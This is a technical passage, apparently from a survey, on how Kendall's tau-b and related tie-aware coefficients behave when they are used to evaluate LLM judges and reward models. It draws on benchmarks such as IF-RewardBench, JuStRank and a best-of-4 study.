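System prompts also produced strongly negative scores. About a fifth of the instructions with system prompts came from IHEval, a dataset in which the system prompt often conflicts with the user's request. The gold order favours the response that obeys the system prompt. On this subset, 14 of the 16 judges tested had a negative tau-b, as low as −0.568 for GLM-4.6. Wen and colleagues found that the judges tended to prefer the response that obeyed the user. An average over the whole benchmark would hide this, because a judge that is reliably wrong on a small group of prompts can have the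 same average as one that is slightly worse everywhere.

On constraint checking, the weaker judges mostly failed by missing violations. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct had an F1 score of 0.801 for recognising constraints that a response met but only 0.151 for violations. Its tau-b was 0.094. Missed violations create ties as well as errors, because responses with different faults all receive full marks. A judge that never noticed a violation would give every response the same score, so its tau-b would be undefined.

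### Pairs without a gold order

Only about half of the pairs in IF-RewardBench have a gold preference, an average of 10.86 out of roughly 22 per instruction. The gold ranking is therefore a partial order, meaning that it leaves some pairs undecided, and the formula for tau-b doesn't specify how to treat them.

Suppose an instruction sets four constraints, and four responses meet them as follows:

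| Response | Length | Format | Tone | Language | Share met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 |
| X | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.75 |
| Y | yes | no | no | yes | 0.50 |
| Z | yes | no | no | no | 0.25 |

W ranks above the other three, and X and Y both rank above Z. X and Y have no gold order, because X is better on format and tone and Y is better on language. A judge that checks every constraint correctly gives the scores in the last column, so it orders all five gold pairs correctly and also puts X above Y. Dropping the undecided pair gives a tau-b of 5/√(5 × 5) = 1. Counting it as a gold tie lowers tau-b to 5/√(5 × 6) = 0.913, even though the judge made no mistake.

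Using the shares as gold scores would also rank X and Y. Wen and colleagues decided against this because it could introduce inconsistencies and ambiguity between constraints. A response that meets three minor constraints isn't necessarily better than one that meets two important ones.

Counting undecided pairs as ties can also produce a gold order that no list of scores can represent. Suppose a fifth response, V, meets only the language constraint. V has no gold order with either X or Z, but X ranks above Z. Any scores that tie V with both X and Z also tie X with Z. Functions that take two lists of scores, such as SciPy's `kendalltau`, therefore can't handle this gold order, and a program has to count C, D and the ties pair by pair.

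A larger example is closer to the average instruction. Seven responses make 21 pairs, and suppose that 11 have a gold preference:

| Judge | Undecided pairs dropped | Undecided pairs counted as gold ties |
|---|---|---|
| All 11 right, no ties | 1.000 | 11/√(11 × 21) = 0.724 |
| 8 right, 3 wrong, no ties | 5/11 = 0.455 | 5/√(11 × 21) = 0.329 |
| 8 right, 3 wrong, ties 6 undecided pairs | 5/11 = 0.455 | 5/√(11 × 15) = 0.389 |

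The right-hand column shows the ceiling that gold ties impose on any judge without ties. Tau-b also favours coarse scores: the last two judges do equally well on the pairs with a gold preference, but the one that ties more of the undecided pairs gets a higher tau-b. This could affect the comparison between the two tasks in IF-RewardBench, since checklist scores tie often and Elo scores seldom do. If undecided pairs counted as ties, part of constraint checking's lead could come from its ties. The lead for Gemini-3-Flash (0.572 against 0.513) is small enough for this to matter, but the lead for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (0.238 against 0.054) is much harder to explain this way.

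The paper defines its metric as the tau-b between a judge's scores and the gold preference relations in each graph, but doesn't state how it treats undecided pairs. Wen and colleagues seem to have dropped them, since an undecided pair is not a preference relation. The published scores are consistent with either dropping these pairs or keeping them as ties. If they were kept, a judge without ties could score at most about √(10.86/21.9) = 0.70 with the benchmark's average counts, and no judge exceeded 0.589 on overall judgment for any type of instruction. People did score above 0.70 on the checklist task, but ties in the scores can raise the ceiling there.

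Gemini-3-Flash's score of 0.513 corresponds to ordering about 76% of gold pairs correctly if the undecided pairs were dropped, or about 86% if they were counted as ties. The best dedicated reward model is close to guessing in both cases, at 57% or 59%. These conversions are rough because they assume no judge ties and treat every instruction as average.

Wen and colleagues say that the project's code repository contains separate scripts for calculating the two tasks' metrics. Anyone who adds a judge should run those scripts, because a new implementation could handle the undecided pairs differently and shift every score. *Skill-RM* (2026), for example, reports overall-judgment results for two new judges alongside scores copied from IF-RewardBench. It states that all the results use the same metric, which the comparison requires.

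Dropping undecided pairs is the better default for a new benchmark built this way, because many of them are not ties. Some have identical checklist results and can reasonably be called ties, but others involve trade-offs. A third group had a Pareto order until the annotators removed it. If the surviving 9,145 preferences are 71.2% of the original number, the annotators removed about 3,700, or more than four per instruction. Those preferences were doubtful, so a judge shouldn't lose points for favoring one response. The data files include every response's result on every constraint, so researchers can separate the pairs with identical results from the rest.

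Removing individual preferences can also leave gaps in the order. The annotators may have kept W above X and X above Y but removed W above Y. Pareto dominance is transitive, so the first two preferences imply the third, but the graph no longer contains it. A tau-b calculated only from the preferences in the graph would leave out how the judge ordered W and Y.

### Three other designs from 2026

Other benchmarks use tau-b for different comparisons. LongJudgeBench compares judges with people on long texts. GenRubric (Chen, Li et al., 2026) tests whether a language model can write rubrics that rank responses the way expert rubrics do. LexRubric, by many of the same researchers, ranks language models and checks whether different judges give the same ranking.

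| | LongJudgeBench | GenRubric | LexRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items ranked | Responses to one query | Eight responses to one query | Whole language models |
| Gold ranking | Human grades or ranks | Scores from an expert rubric | Ranking by legal experts |
| Ranking under test | Judge's scores or ranks | Scores from a generated rubric | Ranking by an LLM judge |
| Tau-b | Per query, then averaged | Per query, then averaged | One value per pair of rankings |
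| Reported with it | Accuracy (main measure), Spearman's rho | Top-1 consistency, accuracy, Spearman's rho | Accuracy, Spearman's rho |

LongJudgeBench reports tau-b for only three of its six datasets. Two of the others contain pairs of texts, for which tau-b can only be 1, −1 or undefined, and the sixth has a single right-or-wrong label per text. LongJudgeBench therefore recommends accuracy as the main measure. A verdict counts as correct only if it matches the gold label exactly, so a tie is an error when people ranked one text above the other.

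This rule can make a judge look worse than chance when it isn't. On a dataset with 16 reports per task, Qwen3-32B without its reasoning mode had an accuracy of 39%, but its tau-b was 0.27, clearly better than guessing. If the human grades had no ties, both figures would fit a judge that ordered about 39% of pairs correctly and 19% incorrectly, and tied the other 42%. Such a judge would be right about twice as often as wrong on the pairs it didn't tie. Comparing its 39% with the 50% expected from a coin toss would be misleading, because a coin toss never ties.

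The GenRubric test covers 700 questions on health, finance, law and research, each with an expert-written rubric. Eight language models answered every question. A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, then checked each answer against both the expert rubric and a generated one, and Chen and colleagues compared the two sets of scores. The gold ranking therefore depends on Qwen3.5-27B as well as the experts. If Qwen3.5-27B misreads an answer in the same way under both rubrics, the error can make the rubrics appear to agree. Repeating part of the test with another model, GLM-5.2, changed the scores only slightly, but GLM-5.2 also applied both rubrics.

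Besides tau-b, Chen and colleagues report top-1 consistency, which is 1 if every response that the generated rubric places first is also first, or tied for first, under the expert rubric. The two measures can favour different systems:

| Rubric writer | Tau-b | Top-1 consistency |
|---|---|---|
| GenRubric-14B | 0.370 | 0.363 |
| GenRubric-8B | 0.364 | 0.376 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.352 | 0.218 |
| GenRubric-4B | 0.340 | 0.321 |
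| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.335 | 0.139 |
| RubricARROW-8B | 0.195 | 0.026 |

GPT-5.2 has a higher tau-b than GenRubric-4B but is much worse at identifying the best response. Ties are probably a large part of the reason. Picking one of the eight responses at random would be right at least 12.5% of the time, but RubricARROW-8B, another specialised rubric writer, has a top-1 consistency of only 2.6% despite its positive tau-b. Its rubrics average about 109 tokens, against about 1,200 for GenRubric-4B. Short rubrics allow few distinct scores, so several responses often tie for first place, and one wrong response among them makes top-1 consistency zero. This rule is harsh for best-of-n, where choosing randomly between the best response and one tied with it would still be right half the time.

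The way Chen and colleagues average tau-b may favor short rubrics. If a rubric gives all eight responses the same score, tau-b is undefined and the question is left out of the average, but top-1 consistency still counts the question, almost always as a failure.

Strong responses are harder to rank against each other. When Chen and colleagues kept only the three responses with the highest expert-rubric scores for each question, GenRubric-8B's tau-b fell from 0.364 to 0.195 and GPT-5.2's from 0.352 to 0.155. A benchmark that mixes weak and strong responses can therefore overstate how well a judge will rank the outputs of a good model.

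LexRubric's scores are much higher because it ranks models instead of single responses. Its main judge, Qwen3.6-27B, marked answers from 18 language models. Three other judges marked the same answers, and their rankings of the models had a tau-b of 0.974 to 0.987 with the main judge's ranking. Eighteen models make 153 pairs, so each ranking ordered only one or two pairs differently from the main judge's. Since there are no ties, the reported accuracies of 98.69% and 99.35% can be calculated from these tau-b values.

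The wide range of the models' scores made agreement easier. Four of the 18 models scored below 18% and the other 14 scored above 56%, so 56 of the 153 pairs were almost impossible to get wrong. Agreement with people was lower. Three legal experts marked answers from six models, none of them among the four weak ones, on 50 tasks. The average tau-b between their rankings and the main judge's was 0.800. Six models make only 15 pairs, so this corresponds to one or two disagreements. On individual criteria, the judge and the experts gave the same verdict 79% of the time.

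## Choosing what to rank and how to average

A benchmark with several models' responses to each of many prompts can produce three different coefficients, and papers call all of them Kendall's tau. Within-prompt tau-b compares the responses to one prompt at a time and averages the results over prompts. Pooled tau-b puts all responses to all prompts in one list. System-level tau first averages each model's scores over the prompts, then compares the judge's ranking of the models with the gold one.

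| Coefficient | Pairs it compares | Decision it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Within-prompt | Two responses to the same prompt | Which response to return or reinforce |
| Pooled | Any two responses, mostly to different prompts | Which responses pass a cutoff that is the same for every prompt |
| System-level | Two models | Which model to use or release |

Within-prompt tau-b suits best-of-n sampling and group relative policy optimization because both compare responses to the same prompt. Pooled tau-b suits a developer who builds a training set by keeping every response that scores above 80, because a score of 80 must then mean the same thing for easy and hard questions.

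Papers use different names for these groupings. Deutsch and colleagues use "group-by-item" for computing correlations within each source sentence and then averaging them. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, use "item level" for a fourth coefficient, which correlates scores across prompts separately for each model and shows whether a judge can tell which prompts a model answers badly. "Segment-level" is even less specific, because the machine translation workshop usually grouped by sentence but pooled in 2021 and used all three groupings in 2022. The choice of grouping affects which judge ranks highest. When Gao and colleagues ranked 32 automatic evaluators on a summarization dataset, changing the grouping altered the rankings more than changing only the type of correlation.

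### How pooling misleads

Suppose a judge scores two responses to each of two prompts:

| Response | Gold grade | Judge score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, first | 9 | 8 |
| Prompt 1, second | 8 | 9 |
| Prompt 2, first | 2 | 1 |
| Prompt 2, second | 1 | 2 |

A judge that reverses the gold order of two responses to each of two prompts has a tau of −1 within each prompt. Pooling the four responses makes six pairs. The two within-prompt pairs are discordant, but the four cross-prompt pairs are concordant if both rankings put every response to prompt 1 above every response to prompt 2. Pooled tau is then (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33. A developer who trusted this positive correlation and used the judge for best-of-2 selection would get the worse response for both prompts.

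More prompts make the problem worse. With M prompts and n responses to each, the share of pairs that belong to a single prompt is

(n − 1) / (Mn − 1).

Within-prompt pairs are a third of all pairs in the example. With 100 prompts like these, each at its own level of quality, their share falls to 1/199, and pooled tau rises to 0.99 even though the judge still gets every within-prompt pair wrong, and those are the only choices it would have to make. With 5,000 prompts and four responses each, only 30,000 of about 200 million pairs are within-prompt. Turning all of them from right to wrong, with the other pairs unchanged, would lower pooled tau by just 0.0003.

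Machine translation provides a real case. *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (2024) introduced "sentinel" metrics, some of which lack information needed to judge a translation. DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, tested one that uses only the source sentence, so it gives every translation of that sentence the same score and cannot rank them. It scored zero within sentences, but its pooled Pearson correlation with human scores was 0.262. That placed it 13th of 26 metrics for English-German, ahead of BLEU at 0.149. The pooled correlation can only reflect differences between sentences in average translation quality, and a pooled tau would have the same flaw.

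Grouping by prompt doesn't remove every such shortcut. Another sentinel sees only the translation, so it can reward fluent writing but can't check the meaning against the source. It came 11th on within-sentence Pearson correlation and sixth on tie-aware accuracy. A within-prompt coefficient controls for prompt difficulty, but a judge can still score well by rewarding style if better responses also tend to be better written.

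Pooling does have a statistical advantage. Across 30 datasets, Gao and colleagues found that pooled coefficients distinguished best between evaluators and ranked them most consistently across random halves of the prompts. Within-prompt coefficients came second and system-level ones last. But this consistency doesn't show that pooled coefficients measure the right thing, since the source-only metric would probably get a similar pooled score on both halves and still be useless for choosing a translation.

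### Averaging over prompts

The usual within-prompt tau-b is a plain mean over prompts, so every prompt has the same weight. The alternative is to add up C, D and the ties over all prompts and apply the formula once. DiIanni and Deutsch propose the equivalent for Pearson's correlation. Their measure uses only differences between translations of the same sentence, but pools them all in a single calculation.

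Averaging tau-b across prompts and computing it from summed counts can give considerably different results when some prompts have more gold ties than others. Suppose each of two prompts has eight responses and the judge never ties. On the first prompt, four responses are correct and the judge ranks them all above the rest, so tau-b is 16/√(16 × 28) = 0.756. On the second, one response is correct and the judge ranks it last, so tau-b is −7/√(7 × 28) = −0.5. The mean is 0.128. Summing the counts gives (16 − 7)/√(23 × 56) = 0.251, which is higher because the first prompt has more than twice as many gold-separated pairs and so counts for more.

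The mean is better for best-of-n, where each prompt requires one decision. Adding up the counts makes more sense when the judge labels pairs for preference optimization, since every pair is then a training example. Adding the counts also avoids undefined values of tau-b on individual prompts, as long as each ranking separates at least one pair in the data.

### A test on best-of-4

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much a pooled correlation can hide. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four responses each: two from Llama-3.3-70B with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. The judge, which the paper identifies as GPT-5, scored each response separately from 0 to 100. The main outcome is recovery, the share of the possible gain from selection that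 the judge captures:

recovery = (quality of judge's pick − quality of random pick) / (quality of best response − quality of random pick),

with each quality averaged over prompts. If a random pick averages 0.70, the best response 0.80 and the judge's pick 0.72, recovery is 20%.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pooled Pearson correlation | 0.471 |
| Within-prompt Pearson correlation | 0.267 |
| Mean within-prompt tau-b | 0.260 |
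| Prompts where the judge picked the best response | 31.6% |
| Recovery | 21.0% |

A random pick would find the best of four responses about 25% of the time, so the judge was only slightly better than chance at this.

To explain the gap, Landesberg splits each score into the average for its prompt and the response's deviation from that average. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Because the deviations cancel out within each prompt, the pooled correlation is a weighted sum of two correlations, one between the prompt averages and one between the deviations:

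pooled r = √(0.74 × 0.81) × r_between + √(0.26 × 0.19) × r_within.

The weights are about 0.77 for the correlation between prompt averages and 0.22 for the within-prompt correlation, so the within-prompt correlation of 0.267 contributes only 0.06 of the total 0.47. A judge that agreed equally well on the prompt averages but ordered the responses to each prompt at random would still have a pooled correlation of 0.41.

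The gap between the pooled and within-prompt correlations should be smaller when prompts differ less. It was smaller on 512 mathematics prompts from Frick and colleagues' benchmark, where only 30% of the variance in correctness was between prompts. The pooled correlation was 0.38 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.30. Recovery was still only 30%, so a small gap doesn't mean that the judge selects well.

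Ties were the other problem. The judge used only about 20 distinct scores and tied 66.5% of within-prompt pairs, compared with 16.1% for the reference scores. On 99% of prompts, at least two responses shared the top score, so the choice between them was random. If scores are normally distributed and have no ties, expected recovery equals the within-prompt correlation. With a correlation of 0.27, a response that the judge scores one standard deviation above average is expected to be only 0.27 standard deviations better than average, so expected recovery is 27%. Actual recovery was lower, which Landesberg attributes partly to ties.

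These figures also show that the method of averaging matters. The judge separated 33.5% of pairs and agreed with the reference scores on 67.6% of the pairs that both separated. C − D is therefore at most 0.352 × 0.335 = 0.118 of all pairs. Adding up the counts over all prompts would give a tau-b of at most 0.118/√(0.839 × 0.335) = 0.22, compared with the reported mean of 0.26. A likely reason for the difference is that prompts where the judge tied all four responses have no tau-b and drop out of the mean.

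### Asking for comparisons instead of scores

A judge that ties two responses may still be able to tell them apart when it sees them together. To test this, Landesberg took 7,000 pairs and compared the judge's separate scores with its verdicts when asked which response was better:

| Method | Ties | Agreement when not tied | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 21.1% |
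| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 61.2% |

Most of the improvement came from breaking ties. On 3,662 pairs that were tied in the separate scores but not in the reference scores, direct comparison picked a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. The judge could evidently detect differences that didn't show up in its scores. These percentages are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad response, and they apply only to choices between two responses.

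Comparing all six pairs among four responses recovered less than scoring each response separately: 12.3% versus 26.2% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and 68.6% versus 79.8% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are small, but they are evidence that pairwise judging isn't always the better way to avoid ties.

### Where the reference scores come from

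The reference scores in the main study came with an existing dataset. Landesberg doesn't say what produced them, although one passage suggests that people did. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what appears to be the same dataset, with 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and the same five kinds of response, including a deliberately bad one that the main best-of-4 analysis leaves out. There, GPT-5 produced the reference scores and the much cheaper GPT-4.1-nano was the judge. The "best" response in the 2026 study is therefore probably the one GPT-5 scored highest, which human readers may not have preferred.

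This makes GPT-5 an odd judge for the main study, since it would mostly fail to reproduce its own scores. A related model, GPT-5.2, had a pooled correlation of 0.87 and a recovery of 69.4% on 500 of the prompts. Landesberg also states that the judge ran at temperature 0, the least random setting, but Landesberg and Narayan say this setting was not available for GPT-5. In a separate test against GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1-nano had correlations of 0.49 pooled and 0.29 within prompts, very close to the main study's 0.47 and 0.27, so the main scores may have come from GPT-4.1-nano. That would change what the study shows about GPT-5, but not the calculation of how pooling hides weak within-prompt agreement. All five judges in the 500-prompt comparison had a higher correlation pooled than within prompts.

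Recovery may also understate how well the judge did. GPT-5 scored each response once, with some randomness, so a response sometimes gets the top reference score by luck. No judge could predict that luck, but it still raises the score for perfect selection. The problem is worst when the responses are nearly equal in quality, as two samples from the same model with the same instructions often are.

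Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4. This is a rough guide at most, because the same analysis puts the correlation needed for 25% recovery at 0.17, yet the main judge had a correlation of 0.267 and recovered only 21%.

### Ranking whole models

Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, tested how well judges rank models. They took the responses of 63 models to 500 difficult prompts and had 48 judges score them all, about 1.5 million scores in total. Eight judges were reward models. The other 40 were ten language models, each prompted in four ways:

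- to give a score from 0 to 100
- to choose one of five labels from "Very Bad" to "Very Good"
- to say whether the response was good, with the probability of "yes" as the score
- to compare the response with one from a fixed anchor model, GPT-4-0314

JuStRank turned each judge's scores into a ranking of the models by several methods, such as taking the mean or fitting a Bradley-Terry model. The gold ranking came from human votes on difficult English prompts in Chatbot Arena.

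The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with the five labels, had a system-level tau of 0.83. If there are no ties, this means it ordered about 92% of model pairs correctly. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, a reward model with only 8 billion parameters, reached 0.82. These values are far above typical within-prompt results because random errors largely cancel over 500 prompts. Prompt difficulty also cancels, because every model answers the same prompts and a hard prompt lowers all the averages.

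Errors that favour one model don't cancel, so a more accurate judge can rank two models wrongly when a less accurate one ranks them correctly. Suppose people prefer model A's response on 60 of 100 prompts and model B's on the other 40. One judge agrees with people on 70 prompts. Of its 30 errors, 18 are on prompts where people preferred A and 12 are on prompts where they preferred B, so it counts 60 − 18 + 12 = 54 wins for A and correctly ranks A first. A second judge agrees with people on 85 prompts, but all 15 of its errors favour B, so it counts only 45 wins for A and ranks B first.

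Gera and colleagues found such biases. Most judges favoured Athene-70B, often ranking it first. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human ranking, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. Judges tended to have lower taus if their biases varied more from model to model (correlation −0.56) and higher taus if they exaggerated the gap between strong and weak models (correlation 0.55). If people preferred one model to another 80% of the time, a judge that exaggerated might prefer it more than 90% of the time. This is poor calibration, but it makes the order of the models easier to detect.

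The researchers also compared their results with RewardBench, which tests verdicts on single pairs of responses, and found that judges that did better on RewardBench were not always better at ranking models. Bias is one possible reason, but the prompts for the language models differed between the two benchmarks, and some reward models may be overfitted to RewardBench. The human votes also came from different prompts and responses than the ones the judges saw, so even a perfect judge might not reach a tau of 1.

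Ranking models only by their results against a single reference model, or anchor, adds errors. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) tested this method on human votes in *The Progress Illusion*. For the ten most common reference models in a set of about 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes, tau with the official ranking was between 0.40 and 0.58. These values are low partly because the method uses far fewer votes. A better anchor can't fix a judge that disagrees with people. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, single-anchor rankings by Qwen3-235B had an average tau of 0.902 with its own ranking from all pairs of models, but only 0.415 with the human ranking.

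### How the choice of items sets the difficulty

Easy pairs raise tau, as in LexRubric, where four of the 18 models were far weaker than the rest. If 80% of the model pairs in a test without ties are so unequal that any reasonable judge would order them correctly, a judge that gets these right and guesses on the rest will have an expected tau of 0.8. That judge would still be no help to a developer who wants to know whether a small change improved a model.

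Xu and colleagues examined this for eight automatic evaluations of language models, with the Chatbot Arena leaderboard as the gold ranking. One was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge compares a model's responses to 805 prompts with those of a GPT-4 model and reports how often the model wins. The length-controlled version corrects for the judge's preference for longer responses. They calculated tau over all pairs of models, then only over pairs whose AlpacaEval scores were close:

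| Pairs included | Tau |
|---|---|
| All | 0.869 |
| Less than 10 points apart | 0.730 |
| Less than 5 points apart | 0.517 |
| Less than 2 points apart | 0.196 |

Without ties, a tau of 0.869 means that about 93% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.196 means about 60%. Papers using this evaluation typically report improvements of around 2 points. Tau fell similarly on the other evaluations when only pairs less than 2 points apart were counted, from 0.773 to 0.207 for Arena-Hard and from 0.867 to 0.076 for MixEval-Hard. The right margin depends on the scale. MT-bench scores only go up to 10, so most pairs are within 2 points of each other, and tau for those pairs is still 0.746. Within half a point, a more typical improvement, it is 0.349.

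The method comes from *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022), which found that the most popular summarization metric was little or no better than chance at ordering systems with realistically small score differences. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) describes a similar pattern in machine translation. It cites correlations with human scores as high as 0.9 over many systems, which fell markedly when only the best few were compared.

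Some decline is unavoidable, because chance errors in either ranking are most likely to reverse the order of close pairs, and the human ranking is also least certain there. Few pairs have the smallest margins, so the values there are erratic. For example, length-controlled AlpacaEval has a higher tau below 1 point (0.280) than below 2. Still, because Xu and colleagues select pairs by the evaluation's own scores, a tau of 0.196 indicates how far to trust a reported lead of less than 2 points.

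The same thing happens within prompts. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad response to the other four, four of the ten pairs for each prompt included it. The pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the original four. Responses from a single model can be even harder to rank. In a pilot with 24 prompts and four samples per prompt from Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini had a pooled correlation of 0.70 with GPT-5.2's scores but a recovery of only 2.2%.

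A best-of-n benchmark should take its responses from the model that will generate them in practice, at the same sampling settings. IF-RewardBench comes close by having one model write all the responses to an instruction. For comparing versions of a model during development, the test set should contain models that differ about as little as those versions do. If it also includes much weaker models, reporting tau separately for the close pairs keeps the easy pairs from hiding the judge's errors.

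## Deciding how ties should count

Responses can share a gold grade because they are truly alike or because they differ in ways the annotator can't see. Kendall drew this distinction in a 1945 article, in a passage that Urbano and Marrero quote. A judge that prefers one of two correct answers to an arithmetic question is wrong, because the answers are equally correct. But if a hurried annotator marks two essays 7 out of 10, the essays probably do differ, and a judge that prefers one of them may be right. Tau-b treats both kinds of tie alike, so researchers need to know how their gold ties arose before they can tell whether tau-b is suitable.

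Judge ties can have either meaning too. The judge in Landesberg's best-of-4 study tied two-thirds of its pairs but could usually pick the better response when shown both together, so it could detect a difference in many of the pairs it had tied.

### Coefficients for each kind of tie

Kendall designed both tau-a and tau-b for ties that come from a failure to see a difference. Urbano and Marrero point out a third case, in which the gold ranking is correct and its tied items really are equal. The judge should tie such a pair, so they suggest counting it as discordant if the judge ranks either item higher. They would also count a pair as discordant if the judge ties it but the gold ranking separates it.

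They left this for future work. Gazeel (2025) took it up in *The Definition of a New Correlation Variant for Rankings With Ties*, a bachelor's thesis that Urbano supervised at Delft. The thesis starts from a distance between rankings, which should be zero only if the rankings are identical, ties included. A distance must also satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that going from one ranking to another through a third can't be shorter than going directly. If reversing a pair adds 2 to the distance, then going from "A above B" to a tie and from the tie to "B above A" must add at least 2 in total, or at least 1 per step. Gazeel also assumes that a pair tied in only one ranking adds no more than a reversed pair, so it must add between 1 and 2.

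Urbano and Marrero suggest the upper end of this range. Gazeel chose the lower end because, when rankings are long, the coefficient for two random rankings then averages close to zero. The mathematician John Kemeny had proposed the same distance in 1959.

The table gives the points for each kind of pair. Adding them up and dividing by N gives the coefficient.

| Coefficient | Concordant | Discordant | Tied in both | Tied in one |
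|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gazeel's variant | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Urbano and Marrero's suggestion | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Tie-aware accuracy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In 2023, Deutsch and colleagues proposed tie-aware accuracy for machine translation. Doubling this accuracy and subtracting 1 gives the coefficient that Urbano and Marrero suggested. Deutsch and colleagues define both versions and recommend the accuracy because it is simply the share of pairs that the judge gets right.

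Gazeel's variant has two drawbacks. It can't reach −1 when there are ties, because two exactly reversed rankings still have the same items tied. For five items with one tied pair in the middle, the lowest possible value is −0.8. Its expected value for unrelated rankings also depends on the number of ties. Concordant and discordant pairs cancel out on average, but some ties coincide by chance. With ties on 53% of pairs in one ranking and 70% in the other, the expected value is 0.53 × 0.70 = 0.37.

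If gold ties mean equal quality, a measure should give the judge credit for tying the same pairs, as tie-aware accuracy does. RewardBench 2 has a separate subset of prompts with several equally correct answers. If gold ties mean that nobody could see the difference, the judge's order on those pairs is neither right nor wrong, so the safest choice is to leave them out, as pairwise accuracy and Somers' D with P_g in the denominator do. In both cases, the judge fails when it ties a pair that the gold ranking separates.

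Real gold rankings often contain both kinds of tie. In the English-German translations that Deutsch and colleagues analysed, about 64,000 of 120,000 pairs had tied human scores. In about 48,000 of these, neither translation had an error, which is good evidence of equal quality. In the rest, the penalties for different errors added up to the same total, which is weaker evidence. Deutsch and colleagues argue that ties in such data are far more trustworthy than they used to be, because expert translators now mark the errors, whereas earlier scores came from crowdworkers.

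### What tau-b does with a gold tie

T_gj doesn't appear in the formula for tau-b, so a joint tie adds nothing to the score directly. It does avoid a penalty, because a pair that the judge separates adds 1 to P_j even if the gold ranking ties it.

This penalty limits a judge that gives no ties to 0.756 when four of eight responses are right. A judge that only marks each response right or wrong, and makes no mistakes, has the same 16 concordant pairs but scores 16/√(16 × 16) = 1, because it also ties the 12 pairs that are tied in the gold ranking.

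The penalty is often too small to distinguish judges that treat ties very differently. Deutsch and colleagues give an example with six items:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Judge 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Judge 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The gold ranking ties six of the 15 pairs and separates nine. Judge 1 reproduces all six ties but puts E above F. Judge 2 orders all nine separated pairs correctly but breaks every tie.

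| | Concordant | Discordant | Joint ties | Tau-b | Tie-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 7/√(9 × 9) = 0.78 | 14/15 = 0.93 |
| Judge 2 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9/√(9 × 15) = 0.77 | 9/15 = 0.60 |

Judge 1 gets one pair wrong and judge 2 gets six wrong, yet their tau-b is nearly the same. Gamma is even worse here, since it gives judge 2 a perfect 1. Deutsch and colleagues conclude that the existing forms of Kendall's coefficient are inadequate when there are ties.

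That conclusion depends on whether the four zeros are truly equal and on what the judge is for. If higher scores are better, best-of-6 with judge 1 would return E, the second-best response, while judge 2 would return F, the best. Judge 1 scores much higher on tie-aware accuracy because six of the 15 pairs are among the four worst responses, which best-of-n should never return. In reinforcement learning, the false differences judge 2 finds among those four responses would matter more, because training would reinforce some of them over others.

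### When tying raises tau-b

A judge can also raise its tau-b by tying pairs that the gold ranking separates. The judge in the five-response example has a tau-b of 0.504, and all three of its ties are on gold-separated pairs. If the judge guessed at random on those pairs instead, C − D would stay at 4 on average, but the judge would separate all ten pairs. Its expected tau-b would fall by about 0.08, to 4/√(9 × 10) = 0.422.

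Tying can pay even when the judge does better than guessing. Let a judge tie k pairs that it used to separate, and let s be the number of these it had right minus the number it had wrong. P_g stays the same, and the new value is

tau-b = (C − D − s) / √(P_g × (P_j − k)).

The numerator shrinks by a fraction s/(C − D). If k is small compared with P_j, the denominator shrinks by a fraction of about k/(2P_j), the 2 coming from the square root. For a judge with a positive tau-b, tying therefore raises it if

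s/k < ½ × (C − D)/P_j.

The left side is the net concordance per pair among the pairs in question, and the right side is half the judge's average. A larger k raises the limit slightly.

A judge that orders 21 of 28 pairs correctly, with no ties in either ranking, has an average net concordance of (21 − 7)/28 = 0.5 per pair. It therefore gains from tying any pairs on which its net concordance is below half that, 0.25, which means an accuracy below 62.5%. Suppose its accuracy is only 60% on pairs of neighbours in its own ranking, and it gives its first and second responses the same score, then its third and fourth, and so on. This ties four pairs and lowers the numerator by an expected 0.8, but tau-b rises from 0.5 to about 13.2/√(28 × 24) = 0.509. The judge has discarded useful information for this small gain, and a best-of-8 user now has to choose between the top two responses at random.

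Tau-a and Somers' D with P_g in the denominator don't have this problem. Their denominators don't depend on the judge, so tying pairs raises the score only if the judge had more of them wrong than right.

An older variant, from 2010, has the opposite bias because it counts a judge's tie as an error whenever the gold ranking separates the pair. Breaking ties at random therefore raises the coefficient on average. Deutsch and colleagues found that it raised the coefficient from −0.459 to about 0.15 for MaTESe, a translation metric that marks errors and adds up their penalties.

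Under tie-aware accuracy, a judge should predict a tie whenever a gold tie is more likely than the judge's preferred order being correct. This is reasonable for a single pair but has an odd result when gold ties are common. A metric that gives every translation the same score gets 0.534 on the English-German data, because 53.4% of the pairs are gold ties.

### Prompts without a tau-b

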